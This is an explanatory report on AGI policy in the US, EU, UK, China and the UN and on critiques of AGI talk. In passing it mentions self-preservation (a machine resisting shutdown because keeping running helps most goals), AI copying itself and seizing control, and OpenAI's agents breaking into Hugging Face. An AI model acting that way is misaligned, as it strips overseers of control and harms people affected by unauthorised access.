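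Local opposition to data centres was strong. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them, and in a Gallup poll 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area. This opposition may affect AGI policy indirectly, through the politicians it helped to elect. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. Still, Democrats can't assume that voters chose them for their AI policy, since about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on it.

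### What awaits the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Sanders used his speech on 2 December to prepare for that. He called AI a "national emergency", although only the president can formally declare one. The Senate Commerce Committee has not acted on his bill since receiving it in September, and he plans to introduce it again.

He is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can call hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill proposing the ban went to a different committee. Democrats are divided over the ban, and even if they united behind it, they would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

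On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from aligning their bills with the legislative framework the White House released in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A law based on this framework might pass but have almost nothing to do with AGI.

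Mandatory incident reporting looks like the most promising safety measure. Clayton's task force is considering it, the FRONTIER Act would require it, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed it for failures including loss of control and unsafe self-improvement. The reports would also give forecasters better evidence about what happens inside the laboratories. Lawmakers have yet to decide whether a federal law should override state AI laws, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrive.

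Two days before Sanders spoke, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which the industry immediately opposed. At one doubling every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, a small but real delay. The next day, Amazon announced Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify.

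Sanders also wants the ban to be an issue in the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September, as quoted in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will no longer need people by January 2029, when the winner will take office.

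## What do other governments and international bodies say?

American candidates are only starting to discuss superintelligence, but European leaders were warning in 2023 that people might lose control of AI. Hardly any of them have given a date. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave one in May 2025, and scientists asked her to retract it. Britain's prime minister avoids the term AGI but now warns about AI that builds its own successors. China's leaders use a term that may or may not mean AGI.

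### A search for AGI in official documents

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* is a working paper by Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, which Athens University of Economics and Business issued on 26 May 2025. It covers official AI documents from the EU, bodies such as UNESCO and the African Union, and 11 countries: Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers found the term AGI in none of the laws they examined. They also counted ten words or word stems, such as "risk", "safe" and "ethic", in most of the documents. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the EU's AI Act.

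They suggested that lawmakers may believe existing laws can cope with AGI, or may see no need for special laws until somebody has built it. Another possible explanation is that a law can cover very capable machines without using the term "AGI". For example, the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not anyone considers a model AGI.

The result also depends on which documents the researchers chose. They picked countries whose documents were freely available online. For the EU they used only the AI Act, although the Commission's AI Continent plan, published seven weeks earlier, names AGI. India's strategy dated from 2018 and Norway's from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

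Russia's national AI strategy, which is in the sample, discusses AGI under another name. It describes a "universal (strong)" artificial intelligence that could think, solve varied problems and adapt as people do, and calls building it a complex scientific problem. India's strategy briefly explains how general AI differs from narrow AI. Read cautiously, the Athens study shows that none of these governments had a law about AGI in spring 2025. The United States passed one that December, Section 1535, but it doesn't define the term.

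### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

Von der Leyen repeated the AI industry's most serious warnings before she repeated its timelines. In her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, she echoed an open letter's call to make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch contrasts her speech with Commission documents from 2021, which did not list societal collapse among AI's risks.

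At the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage.

She was arguing for a more flexible budget, on the grounds that nobody negotiating a seven-year budget can know what technology will look like at the end of it. The current budget runs from 2021 to 2027 and is worth about €1.2 trillion, and its negotiators committed 90% of the money in advance.

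The Commission's wording changed several times in nine months:

| Date | Where | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Von der Leyen at the AI Action Summit, Paris | "Some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year |
| 9 April 2025 | AI Continent plan | The next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 20 May 2025 | Von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference | "We expect" AI to approach human reasoning next year |
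| 10 November 2025 | A Commission spokesperson | No prediction of human-level AI next year |

In the February version, which the Commission published as *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), von der Leyen reported what other people believed. By May it was the Commission's own expectation. The comparison with 2050 made the change look even larger. Forecasts from around 2020 with dates near 2050, such as Ajeya Cotra's, were for machines that could do far more than "approach human reasoning". If von der Leyen had one of those in mind, she was comparing it with a new forecast of something easier to achieve.

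The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the evidence for the May claim public and published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November 2025. The letter first had 73 signatories, from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200.

CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that, according to the signatories, the Commission based the claim on remarks by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang. All three run companies that profit when governments have high expectations of AI. The Czech blog *AI a velka ocekavani 4* (2025) reproduces part of the letter, which calls the remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The scientists wanted von der Leyen to retract the claim, have her staff check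 companies' claims properly, and get independent scientific advice.

The Commission's answer was milder than the budget speech. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

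The scientists were right about the sources. The Commission could have cited a survey of AI researchers or a panel of forecasters, most of whom expected human-level AI much later. But the signatories also claimed, in CADE's summary, that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That was too strong, because there was some data, though people could reasonably dispute how much it showed. METR had published its first time horizons two months before the speech, and o3 had done extremely well on competition mathematics.

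Some accounts of the dispute also exaggerated what von der Leyen had said. MLex reported her as claiming that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, when her word was "approach". The headline of Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, uses the word "superintelligence", which does not appear in the disputed passage. A LessWrong commenter thought people should read her as moving towards shorter timelines in general, rather than making a precise prediction. She probably did intend that, but a listener who heard "next year" could hardly have known that.

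With four weeks of 2026 left, her claim looks much more plausible than it did to the scientists. GPT-5 had already scored most of the points for reasoning about new problems on Hendrycks's scale, which is approaching a well-educated adult in any ordinary sense. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median player, and Claude has helped with the Riemann hypothesis.

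If her listeners took her to mean machines as generally capable as people, the claim has not come true. Astra's results on data science tasks are uneven, and current models still have trouble retaining what they learn. The forecast was also hard to get wrong, because "approach" is a vague word. Even if the executives guessed well, the Commission could not have known that they would, so the objection to how it chose its evidence still applies.

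Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also went further than the evidence. In a speech on digital sovereignty, he said that machines now "surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". His claim is about the present and is much bolder than von der Leyen's. Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), quote him in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and worry about the consequences of such beliefs. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

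### Britain: from Sunak to the "Manchester Compact"

For three years, British prime ministers have discussed the risk of losing control of AI. On 26 October 2023, at the Royal Society in London, Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what he called "super intelligence", but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. A week later, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at his AI safety summit. It warns of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI but doesn't mention AGI.

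Labour won the UK's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The following week, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill with a single regulator.

By December 2025, more than 100 members of the UK's two houses of Parliament had backed a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That month, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) described superintelligence as AI that can "outcompete humans at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in nearly the same way, so the British debate has the same problem of overlapping terms as the American one. The campaign group PauseAI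 quotes a House of Lords Library briefing on "passive loss of control", which happens when people stop supervising AI properly, even if the AI does not resist control.

UK ministers have been more willing to call AI important than to predict AGI. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI "likely the most significant technology in human history" in the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table.

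In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham at Prime Minister's Questions about a report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from British government testers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had just warned of a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity within ten years. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The exchange exposed a weakness in the British position, which is that companies can withhold models from the government's testers, even though those testers are among the best in the world.

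Burnham was more worried by 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors of the government's AI Security Institute had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read MPs the directors' conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were "highly uncertain". The directors also told him there was no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

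Part of the evidence is a trend in hacking. The institute had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February it estimated the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, tasks become 2.8 times as long if they double every eight months, and 5.3 times as long if they double every five. This is good evidence about hacking, but weaker evidence about whether AI can run a research programme without people, which is what Burnham fears most.

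His answer is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
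- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement refers to recursive self-improvement and never uses "AGI" or "superintelligence". This wording is sensible because inspectors could find out how much of a laboratory's research people still direct, and the earliest forecasts are about the same thing.

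The timetable is harder to defend. The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the institute's five-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks holds, AI will by then complete tasks about five times as long as it can today. Lifland and colleagues think AI systems that are better researchers than the best humans will probably exist before the end of that year. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit, and the institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

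Burnham also needs Washington's cooperation, because most of the leading developers are in the United States. Trump has dismissed the idea of guardrails, and the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

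At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and another £500 million for testing frontier AI and defending public services against attacks. He also promised to pass a cyber security bill that would make hospitals, energy companies and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. That is useful after the attack that badly disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in November. But the bill regulates organisations that AI could harm, while he only asked AI developers to be transparent.

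### What China means by "general" AI

The official Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, or "general artificial intelligence", where *tongyong* means general in the sense of usable for many purposes. It is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but also a common translation of "general-purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act. General-purpose AI in that sense need not match people at anything. Because Chinese often uses the same term for both, a translator into English has to guess which the writer meant.

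The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the difference matters most in a statement by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. On 28 April 2023 it told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to encourage innovation and to guard against the risks. If it meant AGI, China's most powerful politicians endorsed the pursuit of human-level machines; otherwise, they endorsed chatbots and similar systems five months after ChatGPT appeared, as many governments did.

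Official usage supports both readings. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. These were plans for general-purpose systems, and covered computing power, training data, large language models, and uses in medicine, public services and driving. However, the same words appear in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, whose scientists want to build machines that think as broadly as people.

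The Politburo's statement probably referred mainly to general-purpose AI, given its timing and what Beijing did next, but an official who hoped for AGI could have read it as encouragement. The statement is weak evidence that China was racing to AGI, something the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Congress to do in 2024.

The ambiguity also affects the Athens study. Koundouri and colleagues looked mainly at Chinese rules for online services, including recommendation algorithms and generative AI, plus one on weather forecasting. Their sample did not include the Politburo's statement. If it had, finding "AGI" in it would have depended on the translation.

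China's best-known plans set dates for AI leadership and adoption rather than for AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These adoption targets concern how widely AI is used, while most American forecasts concern what a laboratory can build. A country could meet the targets with today's models, and building AGI in a laboratory would not guarantee meeting them.

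Xi Jinping was similarly practical at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, where he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. China may still be interested in AGI, since a government might keep such a programme quiet and Chinese companies have said openly that they want to build it.

A Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity also warned, in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai and said countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development with safety.

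### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, the United States and China used different names for their planned talks on AI. After Trump met Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It said both governments had agreed to the name. China said it valued the United States' use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

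Washington's reason is fairly clear, since Trump was about to rename AI across the federal government.

China's reason for using "AI" instead has to be inferred. Only a space separates Trump's "super intelligence" from "superintelligence", and written Chinese has no spaces between words. The literal translation, *chaoji zhineng*, is already the usual term for machines that far surpass people, so a Chinese reader would have thought the two presidents had arranged talks about such machines. By using "AI", Beijing avoids this misunderstanding and doesn't have to adopt an American president's brand name.

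The two names may therefore refer to the same subject. Choosing one name would not settle the more important question of which events each side has to report through the incident channel. A government that treats every AI failure as reportable will send far more messages than one that reports only a loss of control.

### The United Nations

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any UN body, but it has so far used none of them on AGI. It held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, which Britain chaired. Jack Clark of Anthropic told members that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. In September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired another debate and borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub.

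Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Washington. The Associated Press reported their warning that AI could be a risk to everyone. It is unusual for competitors to tell the Council that their own products may be dangerous, but a briefing creates no obligations. A binding decision would need the consent of the five permanent members, including the United States and China.

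The UN General Assembly has chosen to collect evidence first. In August 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel reviews existing research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and reports every year, but it may not tell governments what to do. It also covers only civilian uses, which excludes much of what worries defence ministries about AGI. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

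An expert group led by the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (May 2025) for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents that has no power to commit the Assembly. People sometimes call it the UN's report on AGI, which overstates its authority. The experts thought AGI might arrive within the decade and proposed a special session of the Assembly, a global observatory to watch for AGI, a certification system, a treaty, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. Koundouri and colleagues made a similar proposal the same month, for a global framework and an international body to monitor high-risk AI.

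*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, describes AGI as usually meaning a system that can match or exceed people "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It gives no date of its own but contrasts the forecasts of two company leaders with those of researchers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin suggested that it would come before 2030. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave only a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047.

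The survey, however, used a much more demanding definition than the ITU's, so a diplomat who relied on the ITU's summary would think the researchers and executives disagreed more than they do.

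## Whose interests does talk of AGI serve?

The scientists who asked von der Leyen to retract her forecast objected that it came from executives with an interest in it. Other critics extend the complaint to most public talk of AGI, including both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction. Some of them think the idea of AGI is confused, and others think companies profit from it. These are separate criticisms, and companies could profit from the idea even if AGI arrived next year.

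### Objections to the idea itself

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an illusion in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He traces the fear of AGI to three mistakes: believing that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited and all-purpose, crediting the machine with human motives such as a wish to survive, and assuming that superior intelligence brings physical power.

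His best point is about power. A machine can't build a power station by thinking, and it depends on people for chips and electricity. His point about unlimited intelligence matters less, because most definitions of AGI require much less. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require only the abilities of a well-educated adult. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual reply about motives, which is that a machine needs no human desires to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running.

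In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. People first have to turn each new method into products and then reorganise their work around them. In a survey they cited, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. In a later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that something had changed. Greg Brockman's claim in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI fits their view, since the claim had no particular effect.

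The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is strong for hospitals and schools, but weaker for AI research, where a laboratory can use its own model as soon as it is ready. AI agents can also affect organizations that haven't adopted them, as when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal for researchers and describe six traps. In one, which they call "generality debt", a team that promises a system for everything can put off deciding what the system is for, and therefore which tests it has to pass. Salvaggio, a co-author, considers AGI a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals.

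AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, partly supports them. It had a narrow aim and a clear test, and it won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize. But DeepMind was founded to pursue AGI, so that goal didn't prevent the company from building a useful, narrow program and may have helped to pay for it.

### What companies gain from the promise

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has dismissed concerns about data centres' harm to the climate on the grounds that people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing it. By this reasoning, nobody has to justify the harm done by today's machines, because a future machine will make up for it. AI Now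 also thinks talk of AGI shifts authority from people who know a field, such as nurses and teachers, to people who know AI.

According to AI Now, the promise of AGI helps companies attract investment and avoid government interference. There is good evidence that it attracted investment in at least one case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion in March 2025 although it had no product. They can only have been paying for the promise and for Sutskever's reputation.

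It is harder to tell whether talk of AGI has drawn investment to the industry as a whole. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT may account for much of that without any promise of AGI. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about warnings of extinction, which some critics also credit with attracting investors. AI Now also overstates its case when it says companies constantly claim that AGI is "months or weeks away". Later in the same chapter, it gives the industry's bold claim as "as little as two years".

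The evidence on government is mixed. According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it. Congress has imposed no rules on AI models, which fits AI Now's account. But it has also repeatedly failed to pass a bill on children's safety online, and that failure can be explained without talk of AGI.

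AI Now's historical comparison is more worrying for taxpayers. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed by its own standards.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how such a promise could last for decades. Ordinary hype is about a product, and people are disappointed if it doesn't work. But nobody agrees on what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come or how it would make money, so no result can count as a failure. He thinks the uncertain date is especially useful because companies can call AGI imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and distant when someone asks for results. Sam Altman has promised dramatic falls in the price of many goods, but has also suggested that after AGI the world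 will mostly go on as before.

The vagueness is real, but Belsunces Gonçalves offers little evidence that companies move their dates to suit their finances. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. In 2011, Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same date in 2023, after the industry's finances had changed greatly. Some forecasts are also specific enough to be proved wrong, including Anthropic's for early 2027. If both hopes and fears count as hype, almost anything an executive could say about AGI would seem to confirm the theory.

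### Republicans who distrust the warnings

In September 2026 several Republicans in Congress voiced a similar suspicion from the opposite political side. After Altman and Dario Amodei called for slower development, Representative Troy Downing of Montana, who founded an online calendar company, complained of "a false sense of urgency". *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports his argument that anyone predicting doom could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans who seemed to trust the technology but distrust the largest companies that make it.

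Downing's inference is too quick. A fishing crew may sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and still keep fishing without one, because a crew that stopped alone would lose its income and save few fish. An AI company that stops alone may likewise lose its customers to a rival that continues. Downing would have a better case against a company that refused even cheap precautions or opposed the rules it had asked for.

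Representative Brad Knott of North Carolina, a former federal prosecutor, suspected big businesses of wanting "to leverage big government to suppress competition". This can happen. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a company with $50 million would spend a fifth. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as California does. Knott's suspicion is therefore a good reason to read a bill's thresholds carefully, rather than to reject every bill.

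Other Republicans doubted Congress more than they doubted the companies. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject was too complex to legislate on before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought Congress lacked the expertise, though he also wanted AI to have a kill switch.

Republicans were divided. Jay Obernolte, who leads the House's AI task force, feared "a Chernobyl moment" if Congress waited. Mike Lawler of New York and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed standards that would let an organisation identify every AI agent on its network and disconnect it. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI, and Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Hindustan Times reported.

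Some on the left distrust the executives just as much but want the opposite policy. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". She still thought their warnings deserved attention, but wanted Congress to take its advice from independent experts and affected communities, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, called Congress "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI. Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine or aircraft.

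Johnson's position would give the companies more influence than most of the proposals Knott fears would. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, can produce rules that keep out competitors, or no binding rules at all.

### What the money shows

Companies have to disclose some of their political spending, so part of this argument can be checked against public records. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its total for 2023. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

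In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a paper it sent to European officials in 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that by September 2026 OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

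If leading companies warned of disaster mainly to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals, they would probably spend heavily to get them. Anthropic's gift fits that theory, but it fits a sincere belief in the danger equally well. Brockman gave money to the other side. The *Time* documents fit AI Now's account better, since they show a company that spoke of AGI's enormous importance in public while asking for lighter obligations on its existing products.

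None of these records shows that talk of AGI changed a vote or a law. Critics infer such an influence from who benefits, often by analogy with the tobacco industry, whose internal papers showed that companies had publicly disputed dangers they knew about. The nearest equivalent for AI is the correspondence released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2015, before the company existed, Altman wrote to Musk that people probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Altman expressed this fear in private, years before he had a product to sell, but he was writing to a rich man who shared it and soon became one of OpenAI's main funders. It is therefore unclear from the letter whether he was motivated by belief or interest.

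### How much does a motive matter?

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. An umbrella seller gains when people expect rain, but his forecast of rain may still be right. Finding out whether AGI is near requires examining the evidence on AI's abilities, regardless of who benefits from the answer.

Motives do affect how much to learn from someone's word alone. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is about to become extremely dangerous. An executive would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings also attract attention and investors. After hearing the executive, the legislator should raise the estimate only to 14%:

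(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.14

A more cautious, independent scientist would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. After that scientist's warning, the same calculation gives a 40% chance that the danger is real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an interested party's warning is weak evidence for a danger and no evidence against it.

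People who don't run AI companies have also given such warnings. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the best known. People outside the companies still have reputations to consider, and some researchers depend on donors who worry about AI. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, though readers can check the paper's arguments for themselves.

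An action that hurts a company's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. Anthropic partly met Downing's challenge in November when it decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, because the delay gives competitors time to catch up. But the delay is a small sacrifice compared with stopping, and a company about to ask for a legal limit on the pace of AI development has reasons to appear responsible. In 2024 whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about risks. That complaint is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies exaggerate danger for publicity.

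Other people profit from saying that AGI is distant or harmless. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation has the same incentive. Nick Clegg dismissed much speculation about future AI while he ran Meta's global affairs. Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argues that superintelligence is arriving. The company had commercial reasons to welcome either message, so its interests aren't evidence of which man was right.

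### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both, and about how they are connected. His question is fair, but attention might still be limited in practice, and researchers can measure whether it is.

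*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

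The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

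| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The effects are small. Even the largest in the first row moves opinion by only 7% of the scale's full length. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant.

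Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. Its corrected p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, but that alone is a poor reason to dismiss it. A better reason is that the larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures for that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, though a slight fall remains possible. Participants in the third study also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

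This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias, misinformation or job losses. It tells us less about the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas legislators have to choose which risks to spend time on. The House had little time left before the election when Jacob Coxon's warning reached it, and any time spent on extinction could not be spent on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to treat AI as human, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

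Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction in politics and found little. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. If the distraction argument were right, we would expect the reverse, though this is only one governor in one year. The researchers accept that there are some trade-offs, for instance when cleaning biased data would do nothing about a more distant danger. A proper test would compare hearing time, staff and research grants before and after 2023. Experiments with headlines can't measure the effect of lobbying, because a lobbyist may change a clause in a bill without changing what any voter thinks.

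### Who should decide whether to build it?

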